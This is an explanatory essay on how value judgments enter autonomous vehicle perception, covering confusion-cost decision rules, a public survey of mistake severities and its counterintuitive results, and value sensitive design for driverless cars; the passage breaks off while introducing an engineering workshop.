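# Eliciting user values for autonomous vehicle design: participation and psychological limits

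## How a driving computer turns probabilities into decisions

Value elicitation for automated vehicles means asking people what matters to them in driving and putting their answers into a form that engineers can use. A value is something a person holds to be important or right, such as protecting pedestrians. Methods include surveys, design workshops, a settings menu for the car's owner, and public consultations. The people asked can include any stakeholder, meaning anyone the car's behaviour affects, such as a cyclist who never rides in an automated car but meets one at a junction. The answers are useful to engineers because the car's software works with estimates that are sometimes wrong, and somebody has to decide which errors the car should risk in order to avoid others.

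Such cars already carry many paying passengers. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, operated in 15 US cities at the end of October 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that September, about 357,000 a week, according to the regulator's data analysed by Hubbard (2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In China, Baidu's Apollo Go covered 30 cities by October, and its rival Pony.ai ran 2,768 robotaxis (Huxiu, 2026, *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？*). London's first service opened in September with a human still in the driver's seat, because the cars run under private-hire licences, which require one (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*).

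### What the network outputs

An automated car usually carries several kinds of sensor, including cameras. A neural network processes each camera image and gives every pixel a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as road, building, person or traffic sign. Engineers call this semantic segmentation. Much of the research uses Cityscapes, a public collection of street images from 50 European cities, with 19 classes of object. Other networks, called detectors, draw boxes around objects and give each box a confidence score, which the car's computer must also turn into a decision.

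In *What Should AI See?*, Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022) give the example of a driving computer that rates an object ahead as 51% likely to be road and 49% likely to be a person. These percentages measure how likely each label is to be right, but not how bad a mistake would be, which the researchers went on to ask the public about. Mistaking road for a person causes a needless emergency stop, while mistaking a person for road could kill a pedestrian. The car therefore needs a rule for choosing a label from the probabilities, and more than one rule is available.

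### Two rules for choosing a label

The simplest method is to choose the class with the highest probability. This maximum-probability rule is the default in deep learning, and it classifies the object above as "road".

The alternative uses confusion costs. A confusion cost is a number for how bad it is to take one kind of object for another. Write c(k, y) for the cost of reporting class k when the object really belongs to class y. Put these numbers in a grid, with a row for each reported class and a column for each true class, and the result is the confusion cost matrix. Its diagonal holds zeros, since a correct label costs nothing. If p(y | x) is the probability that the network assigns to class y for image x, then

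expected cost of reporting k = Σ c(k, y) · p(y | x), summed over all classes y

and the cost-based rule reports the class for which this sum is smallest. Nothing here is special to cars. *Decision-Focused Sequential Experimental Design* (2026) gives the same formula as an example of cost-sensitive classification in general.

Chan and colleagues illustrate the rule with a patch of image that shows either street or a dog. The network's output is 60% street and 40% dog. They assume that missing the dog is twice as bad as seeing a dog that isn't there, so c(street, dog) = 2 and c(dog, street) = 1. The expected costs are:

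- for reporting "street": 0 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.4 = 0.8
- for reporting "dog": 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.4 = 0.6

The cost-based rule reports a dog, although street is the likelier label.

Multiplying every cost by the same positive number does not change the car's decisions, because it multiplies all the sums equally. Someone who considers every mistake ten times as serious as a neighbour does will therefore get a car that behaves the same way as the neighbour's. Only the ratios between costs matter, but 19 classes produce 342 possible confusions, each with its own cost. For this reason, *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules* (Chan, Rottmann and colleagues, 2019) merges the classes into six groups, which still leaves 30 costs to set.

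### The threshold for reporting a person

With only two labels, "person" and "no person", the matrix shrinks to a single ratio. Let p be the probability that a person is there, M the cost of missing that person, and F the cost of a false alarm. Reporting no person has an expected cost of p · M. Reporting a person has an expected cost of (1 − p) · F. It is cheaper to report a person when

(1 − p) · F < p · M, which rearranges to p > F / (F + M).

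Divide the top and bottom of the fraction by F and write R for M / F, the cost of missing a person divided by the cost of a false alarm:

report a person when p > 1 / (1 + R).

If both mistakes are equally bad, R is 1 and the threshold is 50%. At R = 2 the threshold is one third, which is why the dog's 40% probability was enough. At R = 10 it drops to about 9%, and at R = 1,000 to about 0.1%. Ratios this large are not unusual. Chan and colleagues note that a segmentation network's output shifts gradually only when the costs grow by powers of ten.

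The 51/49 case is easy to decide with this formula. Any R above 0.51/0.49, or about 1.04, changes the car's answer from "road" to "person", and almost everyone would agree that hitting a pedestrian is at least 4% worse than braking for nothing. The decision is harder when a pedestrian is unlikely. If the probability of a person is 2%, the car should report one only if a miss is more than 49 times as bad as a false alarm, and reasonable people might disagree about whether it is.

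Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, build this threshold into a detector meant for rain, fog, snow and sand. Their setting λ, which is the same quantity as R, is the number of false alarms a user will accept to avoid one missed object. The detector keeps a box when the probability that it holds a real object is at least 1/(1 + λ). They developed this setting because the usual alternative, a limit on the share of objects missed, doesn't specify how many false alarms are acceptable. When they held misses to 20% of objects, the detector produced from 1.6 to 117 false alarms per image depending on conditions, with the most at night. Choosing a limit on misses is as much a value judgment as choosing λ, but whoever sets the limit learns only afterwards how many false alarms it causes. The evaluation of the λ setting was still at the planning stage.

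The threshold makes sense only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 30% of the boxes with a score of 30% contain an object. If a network's scores run too low for pedestrians in fog, the car will miss more of them than the chosen R implies, without anyone having decided that it should. Taylor and colleagues therefore estimate new probabilities from the detector's output before they apply the threshold.

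Suppose an engineer asks people for R. Someone who would rather have ten needless stops than one missed pedestrian has expressed a preference, a ranking of two particular options. The value behind it, protecting pedestrians, is broader and is meant to last longer. The answers may contain bias, a systematic shift caused by something that should not matter, such as everyone giving a higher figure because the on-screen scale runs to larger numbers. They may also contain noise, unsystematic variation in one person's answers to the same question. If a respondent gives an R of 100 on Monday and 1,000 on Friday, the threshold falls from about 1% to about 0.1%.

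### The judgment inside the default rule

If every confusion cost is 1, the expected cost of reporting class k is the summed probability of all the other classes, 1 − p(k | x), which is smallest for the class with the largest p(k | x). The maximum-probability rule is therefore the cost-based rule with all mistakes equally bad, which is the case R = 1 in the two-class formula. It treats mistaking a pedestrian for road as no worse than mistaking road for a pedestrian or a building for a tree. Chan and colleagues call this the "robotistic" attitude and stress that an engineer who never thinks about costs has adopted it anyway.

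The maximum-probability rule treats all errors as equally serious. It produces the fewest errors overall, and no one has to defend a number that weighs injuries against delays. But minimizing total errors is an odd goal for a car, since most of what its camera records is road, buildings and sky. *Application of Decision Rules for Handling Class Imbalance in Semantic Segmentation* (Chan, Rottmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a network trained on 19,800 of Volkswagen's street images, which contained about 13 million pixels of persons and 1.5 billion of driveable surface. When a network trained on such data is unsure, the rule tends to favour the common class.

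Chan and colleagues compared it with the maximum-likelihood rule, which divides each probability by the frequency of the class in the training data and picks the largest result. This rule is equivalent to penalizing a missed object more heavily the rarer its class, though it looks just as neutral. On the counts just given, a missed pixel of a person would weigh about 115 times as much as a missed pixel of driveable surface. (The actual ratio varied across the image because they computed frequencies separately for each position.) A ratio of 115 might be sensible for pedestrians, but it comes from counting pixels, and rarity is a poor guide to harm. Traffic signs also get extra weight because they are rare.

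How much the choice of rule matters depends on what the car does with the label. The planner, the software that picks the manoeuvre, could in principle use the full set of probabilities, which would make the maximum-probability rule unnecessary. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) sets up a driving experiment along these lines, assigning a very large collision cost to continuing when a pedestrian or vehicle is close ahead. This moves the value judgment from the label to the manoeuvre, because somebody still has to set the collision cost relative to the cost of stopping.

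Cost-based perception uses both probabilities and values, which it expresses as costs, so describing it as deciding by values rather than by probabilities is imprecise. The maximum-probability rule also uses both, with every cost set to 1.

The term "Bayes rule" can also mislead. Chan and colleagues use it in all three papers for the maximum-probability rule. In decision theory, a Bayes rule is more broadly any rule that minimises expected cost for a given set of costs, and the maximum-probability rule is the special case in which the costs are equal. *Interpretable and Frugal Learning Systems Employing Multiresolution Pyramids and Volterra Kernels* (2026) uses the term in this wider sense, for decisions made pixel by pixel from a cost matrix. Neither usage refers to Bayes' theorem, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

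### Recall, precision and the three matrices

Engineers describe the effect of a decision rule with two measures. Recall is the share of real people (or other objects) that the system finds. Precision is the share of its detections that are correct. In segmentation, engineers usually calculate both by counting pixels. If 100 pixels show a person and the network labels 120 pixels "person", 90 of them correctly, recall is 90% and precision is 75%.

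Lowering the threshold for persons can only add person labels, so recall rises or stays the same, and precision generally falls. In the Volkswagen experiment, switching from maximum probability to maximum likelihood, with no retraining, raised average recall for persons from 48.1% to 73.1% and cut average precision from 61.1% to 37.4%. The 200 test images contained 368 separate patches labeled as person. The maximum-probability rule produced 289 person patches, and the maximum-likelihood rule produced 857. The two rules agreed on most pixels because the network was confident there, and differed mainly at the edges of objects.

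*The Ethical Dilemma* took the step of giving the costs a moral reading. Chan and colleagues took one trained network, ran it on the Cityscapes validation images, and changed nothing but the cost matrix. Their "altruistic" matrix gives priority to everyone in traffic and above all to people on foot. The "egoistic" one looks only to the safety and comfort of the car's passenger, and so puts its weight on solid obstacles such as buildings. The "robotistic" matrix is the maximum-probability rule. They scored the results separately for the part of the image where road is the most common class and the part where sidewalk is. For pixels that show persons the results were:

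| Matrix | Recall, street | Precision, street | Recall, sidewalk | Precision, sidewalk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altruistic | 99.81% | 41.12% | 99.86% | 39.42% |
| Robotistic | 94.98% | 89.87% | 93.93% | 88.36% |
| Egoistic | 70.07% | 93.88% | 54.81% | 95.07% |

For every 100 pixels of real person in the street region, the robotistic matrix finds about 95 and adds about 11 false ones. The altruistic matrix finds practically all 100 but adds about 143 false ones, or some 27 more false pixels for each of the last five it finds. Compared with the robotistic matrix, the egoistic matrix misses 25 more pixels of person and adds only about six fewer false ones. In return, the passenger gets better detection of buildings, with recall in the street region rising from 94.94% to 99.93%, but precision for buildings falls from 80.99% to 15.15%.

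A car that braked for every false detection would be close to unusable, and in the 2022 paper Chan and colleagues count practicability among the values at stake. If automated cars would reduce road deaths, which is the main argument for having them, then making them unusable would also lead to deaths. For the same reason, an absolute rule doesn't work in perception. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving declared in 2017 that the protection of individuals comes before all other utilitarian considerations. Chan and colleagues observe that, on a strict reading, no cost function could permit mistaking a human for something else. In the threshold formula, this means an infinite R and a threshold of zero. Since a segmentation network assigns every class a nonzero probability, the car would classify every pixel as a person and never move.

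Chan and colleagues filled in the matrices by hand, and write that the matrices are not meant to portray altruism or egoism accurately, or to be the most extreme ones possible. The 70.07% therefore does not measure what selfish passengers would choose. The network mostly missed small parts of people who were half hidden behind cars or round corners, so a missed pixel does not necessarily mean a missed pedestrian. The experiment also involved no driving, and a real car would check the camera against radar or lidar. The experiment does show that, with the network held fixed, changing the hand-set numbers can move recall for persons in front of the car by almost 30 percentage points. A better network could improve both recall and precision, but as long as it makes mistakes, someone has to choose between kinds of mistake.

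### Where else values enter

Confusion costs are one of many places where value judgments enter the system. Someone has already chosen the training images, the list of classes and the weight each class gets during training. The three-matrix experiment also involved a small judgment of this kind. Chan and colleagues set a cost of 1,000 on the label "sky" so that the network would never output it, because they believed that overlooking the sky endangers nobody.

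The planner also has to weigh several ways the scene might develop. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) compares methods for doing so. Weighting each possible future by its probability can underplay the unlikely but dangerous ones, while planning for the worst case throughout can make the car too cautious. A mixed method, which plans for the worst case in the first moments and uses probabilities after that, had a collision rate of 0.07% on a standard set of recorded drives, compared with 0.13–0.19% for the other methods. The compromise was also the safer choice here, but that won't always be so.

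Speed is also a value question. Chan and colleagues assume a braking distance of 46.5 metres at 50 km/h and 20.6 metres at 30 km/h. Driving at the lower speed more than halves the stretch of road on which a late detection can be fatal, but it makes the trip longer for everyone in the car. Passing distance involves a value choice even when perception is perfect. A car that has correctly identified a cyclist can squeeze past, wait behind, or swing out towards the oncoming lane, and each option suits different people. An engineer can write such trade-offs down as explicit numbers, as with R, or train the system on people's preferences between recorded drives, which leaves the trade-offs implicit in the trained network.

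## The case for letting the public set the cost of a car's mistakes

At present an engineer usually chooses which mistakes a car should risk, often without noticing that there is a choice. The argument for giving that choice to the public has four premises:

- Somebody has to set confusion costs.
- Engineers have no special authority to set them.
- The people exposed to the risk do have that authority.
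- A survey can obtain those people's judgment.

If all four hold, a car company should ask road users how bad each kind of mistake is and build the answers into its software. Chan and colleagues tried this with an online survey between June 2019 and November 2020, released a preprint in 2022, and published the study in *AI and Ethics* in 2023. They offer the survey as one possible answer to the question of who should decide, but neither recommend using its results in real cars nor advise against it.

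### Who has the authority to decide

The first premise holds because even the default rule sets costs. Better technology may change what is at stake in the choice, but Chan and colleagues argued in 2019 that it will not remove the choice, since a network that outputs probabilities always needs some rule for acting on them. They wrote that in the long run this rule weighs human lives against other considerations. This is hard to dispute, but it leaves open how exact the costs need to be. If every reasonable cost matrix led to the same driving, it would hardly matter who picked one.

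An engineer can measure how often a network mistakes people for road and calculate how many extra false alarms a new cost matrix would cause. Neither figure measures how bad a missed pedestrian is compared with a needless stop. Moral philosophers don't agree on an answer either, since some theories judge a rule by its consequences and others by duties. Chan and colleagues list who might make the decision: the software engineer, the company, a philosopher with a doctorate in ethics, a standards body, politicians, judges, or the public.

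The company and its engineer also have a commercial interest in the result, because passengers, unlike pedestrians, pay for the ride. The researchers refer to an intense public debate over whose safety should come first, and cite a 2016 report in the magazine *Car and Driver* that self-driving Mercedes cars would put their occupants before pedestrians.

Engineers know which cost settings lead to which errors, and most of the public doesn't. A supporter of the survey can accept this and still insist that knowing what a setting does gives nobody the right to decide whether the result is acceptable. That seems correct in principle, but in practice the decision is harder to separate from the technical knowledge, because people who don't know what a setting does may choose one that defeats their own purpose.

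The people exposed to the risk have a claim to a say in the cost of a car's mistakes because they bear the harm. A missed detection can kill a pedestrian who never bought the car, rode in it or agreed to its presence. A false alarm throws the passengers forward and surprises the driver behind. Safety engineering already relies on public judgment in one of its definitions. An industry standard that Chan and colleagues quote defines unreasonable risk as risk that is "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". Engineers can't learn those concepts from crash tests, so somebody has to find out what society thinks.

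People exposed to a risk have a strong claim to be heard, but it is less obvious that they have a right to set the cost of a car's mistakes. Chan and colleagues themselves warn against inferring what ought to happen directly from what people feel is right, since an intuition that most people share may still lead to discrimination against a vulnerable minority. Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)* makes a more modest case for using large online studies of ethical dilemmas, alongside opinion polls and public comment periods, to inform the political process. This is easier to defend than letting the public's answers settle the decision, because it requires only that the people at risk deserve a hearing.

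Both versions depend on the survey working, which Chan and colleagues' study can test empirically. For the survey to work, people must answer honestly, and the numbers they enter must lead the network to make the errors they would prefer. For example, if someone wants a car to protect pedestrians, their answers must produce a car that does.

### How the survey worked

Participants looked at street photographs from the Cityscapes collection. Each photograph had one object marked in red, such as a pedestrian, and the participant judged how serious it would be if the car mistook it for something else. The researchers had merged the Cityscapes classes into six: driveable surface, non-driveable surface, static objects, information such as traffic signs, humans, and dynamic objects such as cars. A marked pedestrian therefore came with five sliders, one for each wrong class the car might report.

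Participants scored each confusion on a slider with seven steps, in powers of ten from 1 to 1,000,000, relative to mistaking a car for a bus. A setting of 1 ("marginal") meant that the confusion was no worse than that mistake, 10 meant "nearly harmless", 100 "fairly harmless", and 1,000,000 "fatal". The researchers used this steep scale because it suited the network and because they wanted participants to see the numbers the software would use. On average, participants rated the survey "challenging".

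If a participant sees a marked pedestrian and sets the slider for "driveable" to 100,000, that number goes into the matrix as a cost of mistaking a human for driveable surface. The cost of the opposite mistake, mistaking empty road for a human, comes from a different photograph, in which a stretch of road is marked and the participant sets the slider for "human". The participant never sees the two mistakes together and is never asked how many needless stops would be worth making to avoid one missed pedestrian.

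The software randomly assigned each participant to answer the whole survey as either a passenger in the self-driving car or someone outside it in traffic. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything else, so a difference between their answers probably comes from the viewpoint. The manipulation was light, however, because both groups saw the same photographs, taken from the car, and only a line of text asked the outsiders to imagine themselves as pedestrians. Participants could also state their gender, age, education, field of work, main means of transport and whether they had a driving licence. Of these, the researchers analysed gender.

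The 520 participants gave 5,045 answers, or about ten each. Of these, 2,744 were from the passengers' viewpoint and 2,301 from the outsiders'. Each answer covered five sliders, so the averages are based on roughly 25,000 settings. The participants were volunteers and may well have been more interested in automated driving than most road users.

### What people answered

The researchers averaged the exponents, so answers of 100 (10²) and 1,000,000 (10⁶) give 10,000 (10⁴). Averaging the raw numbers would give about 500,000, and the highest answers would dominate every cost.

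Outsiders rated mistaking a person for driveable surface at about 324,000 times the cost of mistaking a car for a bus, while passengers rated it at about 55,000 times. For mistaking a vehicle or other dynamic object for driveable surface, the figures were about 51,000 and 9,300. The gap between women and men was wider: women rated mistaking a person for driveable surface at about 447,000, and men at about 40,000. Men did not give a higher average cost than women for any of the five ways of overlooking a person.

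Chan and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether such gaps could be due to chance. They calculated a statistic, F, which divides the variation between two groups' matrices by the variation within the groups. Then they randomly shuffled the group labels a million times, recalculating F each time. If viewpoint made no difference to the answers, the real F should be similar to the shuffled values. Only 0.52% of the shuffled values exceeded the real F for viewpoint, and none did for gender.

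These figures probably overstate the certainty, because the researchers shuffled individual answers rather than whole participants. Someone who tends to push the slider to the right will do so on every photograph, so ten answers from that person contain less information than ten answers from ten people. Shuffling whole participants would be a stricter test and would likely raise the 0.52%. The gender result is statistically stronger, but gender was not randomly assigned, so the gap might reflect another difference between the men and women who took part.

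All the groups differed far more from the maximum-probability rule, which gives every mistake the same cost, than from one another. On the researchers' summed measure of difference between matrices, participants overall differed from equal costs by 14.40, while passengers differed from outsiders by 4.02 and women from men by 3.69.

### What the answers did to the network

Chan and colleagues next put each group's average matrix into the cost-based rule of a segmentation network trained by Nvidia, and ran the network on the Cityscapes validation images. As in their 2019 experiment, only the costs changed. They counted the people the network overlooked within the braking distances for 50 km/h and 30 km/h. A person counted as overlooked if the network correctly labelled half or fewer of their pixels.

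| Source of the costs | Average cost of taking a person for driveable surface | Recall for people | Precision for people | Overlooked, 50 km/h distance | Overlooked, 30 km/h distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passengers | 55,000 | 94.6% | 85.0% | 534 | 77 |
| Outsiders | 324,000 | 93.7% | 86.2% | 607 | 82 |
| Men | 40,000 | 94.2% | 85.6% | 550 | 79 |
| Women | 447,000 | 94.0% | 86.0% | 599 | 81 |
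| Maximum-probability rule | equal to all other costs | 91.8% | 88.2% | 745 | 90 |

The network overlooked fewer people when it used any group's costs than when it used the default maximum-probability rule. Within the 50 km/h braking distance, it overlooked 745 people under the default rule, 607 with outsiders' costs and 534 with passengers' costs. The differences were much smaller closer to the car, where it overlooked 90 people under the default rule and 77 with passengers' costs.

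In the 2022 preprint, the percentages for the 50 km/h distance don't fit the stated total. The preprint gives 2,394 people within that distance and lists the 745 overlooked as 18.9%, but 745 is 31% of 2,394. All five percentages fit a total of about 3,950, so either the total or the percentages must be wrong. It is therefore unclear whether the default rule missed almost a third of the people in that zone or less than a fifth. Comparisons between the rules are still valid because the researchers applied every rule to the same images. For the 30 km/h distance, the counts and percentages both fit a total of 817.

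These are also counts of labelling failures, not near-accidents. The zones cover everyone within a certain distance in front of the camera, including people who were never in the car's path.

The better detection came with more false alarms. For every 100 pixels that show a person, the maximum-probability rule finds about 92 and wrongly labels about 12 others as a person. With passengers' costs, the network finds about 95 and wrongly labels about 17. This trade-off is much milder than with the hand-made "altruistic" matrix of 2019, although that experiment used a different network. Precision fell more for other classes than for people. With all participants' costs combined, it fell by 2.7 percentage points for people, while the average over all classes fell from 94.0% to 85.3%. Nobody tested how those extra errors would affect the driving.

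However, outperforming the default maximum-probability rule is weak evidence for asking the public. An engineer working alone could have made the network detect more people than it does under that rule by penalizing a missed person more than a false alarm. The survey's harder task was to carry each group's particular priorities into the network, and this proved difficult.

### Why higher stated costs missed more people

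In two comparisons, the network overlooked more people when it used the costs set by the group that rated this mistake as worse. Outsiders rated overlooking a person as about six times as bad as passengers did, but the network overlooked 73 more people within the 50 km/h braking distance with outsiders' costs than with passengers'. Women rated it as about eleven times as bad as men did, and the network overlooked 49 more people with women's costs than with men's.

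How readily the network reports a person depends on the ratios between costs. Outsiders and women gave higher costs to missing a person (the column for humans in the matrix), which makes the network more likely to report one. But they also gave higher costs to false alarms (the row for humans), which makes it less likely to do so.

Two invented respondents illustrate the effect. In this example, the network chooses between only two labels, person and road, so the threshold formula 1 / (1 + R) applies.

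- The relaxed respondent gives a missed person a cost of 10^4.5, about 31,600, and a false alarm 10^3.5, about 3,160. R is 10, and the network reports a person when the probability is above 9%.
- The worried respondent gives a missed person a cost of 10^5, or 100,000, and a false alarm 10^4.5, about 31,600. R is about 3.2, and the threshold is 24%.

If the network puts the probability of a person at 15%, the relaxed respondent's car reports a person and the worried respondent's car reports road. The worried respondent's car is therefore more likely to hit a pedestrian, even though that respondent considers a missed pedestrian three times as bad as the relaxed one does. This happens because the worried respondent also considers a false alarm ten times as bad. In exponents, the increase is 0.5 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm. Whenever the exponent for a false alarm increases more than the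 exponent for a miss, the threshold for reporting a person goes up.

The worried respondent's answers are rational, since a needless emergency stop can injure people and a cautious person may sincerely rate both mistakes as grave. Respondents rated how severe each mistake was, but the network used their ratings to decide how much of one mistake to accept in order to avoid the other. Chan and colleagues suspect that their participants did not foresee this and wanted the car to drive more conservatively.

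The arithmetic is more complicated with six classes than in the example because the network weighs them all at once. A half-hidden pedestrian may look as much like a wall or a parked car as like road. Outsiders' average exponent for mistaking a person for driveable surface was 0.77 higher than passengers', so if only that pair mattered, outsiders would have had to raise the cost of the opposite mistake by even more to reverse the result. The researchers attribute the reversal to the row and column as a whole and don't trace it to any one pair of classes.

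The scale's upper limit may also have contributed. Participants could choose only whole steps up to 10⁶, so an average of 10^5.51 means that at least 51% of the outsiders' answers on this mistake were at the maximum. For women the share was at least 65%. These participants could not rate overlooking a person any higher, but they could still raise the cost of a false alarm. On a longer scale, the most worried people might have kept a larger ratio between the two costs.

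The size of the reversal is uncertain. Recall for people differed by only 0.9 percentage points between passengers' and outsiders' costs, and by 0.2 points between men's and women's. The permutation test showed that the matrices differed, but the researchers did not test whether the counts of overlooked people would differ in the same direction in a new sample of 520 participants. The mechanism follows from the decision rule regardless of those counts, and it could affect any survey that collects the severity of each mistake separately.

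A defender of public input can fairly reply that the fault lay with the format rather than the public. One remedy is to ask for the ratio directly, as the number of needless stops a person would accept to avoid one missed pedestrian. Another, which Chan and colleagues propose, is to show participants the consequences of their costs while they set them, using bird's-eye diagrams of the overlooked people in front of the car. The worried respondent could then see the missed pedestrians and lower the cost of false alarms. Both remedies rely on engineers to translate between what people care about and what the software needs. The public might still have the final say over the costs, but whoever designs the translation will influence the answers.

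### General rules and concrete cases

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it towards one person instead. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, gathered more than 40 million decisions about similar dilemmas. Critics of such research object that real cars will almost never face these dilemmas. A survey about the cost of killing pedestrians may seem open to the same objection.

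Chan and colleagues reply by distinguishing the choice of a general rule from the assessment of a concrete case. Someone who chooses a confusion cost matrix adopts a rule for every image the car will ever process. The consequences are probabilistic, and the person choosing doesn't know who will be on the road. The trolley problem resembles a concrete case, which has definite victims, as when a car overlooks a particular cyclist or a van runs into the back of a car that braked for a shadow.

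The objection that dilemmas are rare doesn't apply to the choice of a cost matrix, because the car needs a decision rule before it can drive at all. A critic can still ask whether the matrices that reasonable people would choose differ enough to matter. Chan and colleagues found that the labelled images looked almost the same whichever group's costs were used, and that the differences became clear only in the number of people overlooked. They add that even if those numbers had been identical, someone would have had to examine the rules to find that out, so the possibility that the choice doesn't matter is no reason to skip examining them.

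Critics also say that trolley problems differ morally from real driving. In a trolley problem, everyone knows what each action will cause and nobody has special obligations, whereas a manufacturer has obligations to its passengers and its car acts on probabilities. Chan and colleagues accept that this objection applies to their own survey. People reason poorly about probabilities and uncertain outcomes, and the researchers allow that this might categorically limit the value of survey answers. They cite the reversal as an example. They think showing people the consequences reduces the problem but may not remove it.

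Judging a rule and judging its individual cases can also lead to a conflict that a survey can't settle. Suppose a new matrix reduces total injuries by sparing many pedestrians, but hurts a few more passengers in needless stops. It looks like an improvement as a general rule, but case by case it looks like sacrificing some people for others, which Chan and colleagues call ethically problematic. A consequentialist has to look at the cases to judge the rule. Other moral theories allow the two to be judged separately, so someone could approve the rule without approving every trade it makes. Germany's ethics commission took this kind of position when it ruled out offsetting victims against each other but allowed general programming that reduces injuries.

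Chan and colleagues' survey mixed two levels, the costs and the outcomes that follow from them. Each participant judged one mistake involving a particular person on a particular street, and the researchers averaged these judgments into costs that apply on every street. The resulting matrix treats a pedestrian far back on the sidewalk the same as one in the middle of the lane, even if participants rated them very differently, because both belong to the class "human". The researchers recommend that future surveys cover both levels.

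### What the car industry would need

Two of the study's authors work for Volkswagen and its software company CARIAD, and the paper includes an industry assessment. Carmakers aim for a positive risk balance, meaning that using the system should be less risky than not using it, and they must also avoid unreasonable risk. The assessment supports surveys as a democratic way to learn what people expect of a car's perception, because the definition of unreasonable risk refers to society's moral concepts. According to the assessment, surveys may also increase public trust, and the approach could be a candidate for use in the design process.

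The assessment may understate the increase in false positives. It describes them as staying at almost the same level, but the recall and precision figures imply that the number of pixels wrongly labeled as a person rose by about 30% when all participants' costs were used. Whether a passenger would notice depends on where those pixels were, because a slightly thicker outline around a real pedestrian changes nothing, while a small patch in an empty lane could stop the car.

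It also sets three conditions before a manufacturer could fully use the method. The most demanding is that the carmaker must derive the safety requirements for perception from the behaviour of the whole vehicle, because other parts of the car may correct the camera's errors. A participant rating a confusion as "fatal" can't know how often the rest of the car would have caught it. Another condition is that the survey tasks are clear, because if participants misunderstand a question, the researchers will misread the answers.

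The remaining suggestion is to ask what humans see instead of what they expect a robot to see. A manufacturer could then compare the car's perception with that of ordinary people looking at the same scene. The public would not have to set costs in powers of ten, but deciding whether seeing as well as a human is good enough would still require a value judgment.

The whole-vehicle condition suggests a different division of labour, in which the public could judge outcomes of the complete car, such as injuries, needless stops and delays, and engineers could work backwards to the confusion costs that produce the preferred balance. Chan and colleagues go partway towards this when they recommend adding driving simulations to the questionnaire. Participants would then react to moving traffic, and researchers could compare their behaviour with their questionnaire answers.

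## The case for working out values with stakeholders during design

Participants in Chan and colleagues' survey used sliders to rate how bad it would be for a car to mistake a pedestrian for road. They had no way to say that six classes of object were too few, or that they would prefer a slower car to one that brakes more often, because the researchers had settled those matters before the survey began.

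People who favour involving stakeholders in design object to surveying users only after designers have fixed the options. They argue that most people don't have settled values about automated driving to report, and that people discover and refine their values when they can look at a concrete design, hear how it would affect somebody else, and suggest changes. If so, a one-off questionnaire comes too late to shape the options, and it collects ratings without reasons.

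If designers know why people made their choices, they can work out what to do in cases nobody asked about. A record of choices alone can't show those reasons, a problem that Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) raise about the Moral Machine in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*. Some participants may have spared children because a child is less able to get out of the way, and others because a child has lived less of its life. The first reason also applies to an old man with a walking frame, but the second doesn't.

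Two design traditions build on this idea. Participatory design brings the people affected into the design work. Liao and Muller (2019), in *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions*, trace it to a 1970s political movement that wanted workers and management to decide together which technologies came into the workplace. Value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman introduced in 1996, identifies stakeholders' values and translates them into technical requirements. Unlike participatory design, it lets a design team do much of the work without stakeholders present.

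Stakeholders who take part in design may still have little influence. Designers inform stakeholders when they explain a decision to them, and consult them when they collect their views but keep the decision for themselves. Designers share the decision when they can't go ahead with an option that the stakeholders reject. In *I'm a Designer, So Why Research?*, Sörries says participatory design is rooted in the democratic argument that people affected by a decision should have a chance to influence it. Informing them doesn't meet that standard, and consulting them meets it only if the designers are willing to change something.

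### Three investigations for a family car

Graubohm, Schräder and Maurer (2020), in *Value Sensitive Design in the Development of Driverless Vehicles*, applied value sensitive design to autoELF, a driverless family car that a group of German universities was developing. The car was meant to carry children or elderly relatives with no other adult on board, so it would have to do things a parent normally does while driving, such as noticing that a passenger is ill. The method has three kinds of investigation, which designers repeat as the design develops. Graubohm and colleagues illustrate them with a health monitor.

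In the conceptual investigation, experts identify the stakeholders, their values, and the conflicts between those values. For example, a health monitor serves the passenger's physical welfare but records intimate data, so the experts would note a conflict with privacy.

In the empirical investigation, the team uses interviews, surveys and similar methods to check the experts' assumptions. It finds out whether passengers worry about privacy in this situation and which value they put first. If the answers contradict the assumptions, the team revises the concept before it builds anything. If passengers do object to stored health data, the team writes a requirement that the car delete the data when the ride ends.

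The technical investigation examines how particular sensors and software support or hinder the values, and looks for designs that ease conflicts between them. If some passengers care more about privacy and others more about welfare, the car could leave the monitor off and ask each new user whether to turn it on.

Of the three investigations, Graubohm and colleagues had carried out only the conceptual one, which the design team did alone. It still revealed conflicts that a general statement such as "users value safety" would hide. If the car stops children from changing the destination, for example, the parents gain safety and trust while the children lose freedom. If it opens its doors only at spots it classifies as suitable, passengers avoid hazards but may feel trapped when it drives past where they wanted to get out.

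The team's analysis also shows the limits of working without outsiders. The team listed ten groups of stakeholders, including other road users, but its table of values covers only passengers, their relatives, developers, maintenance staff and control-room operators. It left out other road users because it treated stopping and door opening as matters for the driving software. Yet the choice of stopping place was one of the functions it analysed, and a cyclist on the team might have pointed out that this choice affects cyclists who are riding past when a door opens.

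Nobody outside the team took part, so the study didn't even reach the level of informing people. The researchers planned to interview members of each stakeholder group, which would have counted as consultation, and wrote that a car for the market would also need outside experts.

### Engineers at a crosswalk

In 2016 the US road safety regulator asked makers of automated vehicles how they had handled conflicts between values. Manufacturers and engineering bodies replied that they had no method for this, and a year later the regulator dropped the request. Millar, Paz and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Addressing Ethical Considerations in the Engineering of Automated Vehicles*, tried to supply one by turning value sensitive design into a four-hour workshop. After seven trial runs, they tested it at Stanford with 16 people, mostly engineers, from companies connected with the industry.

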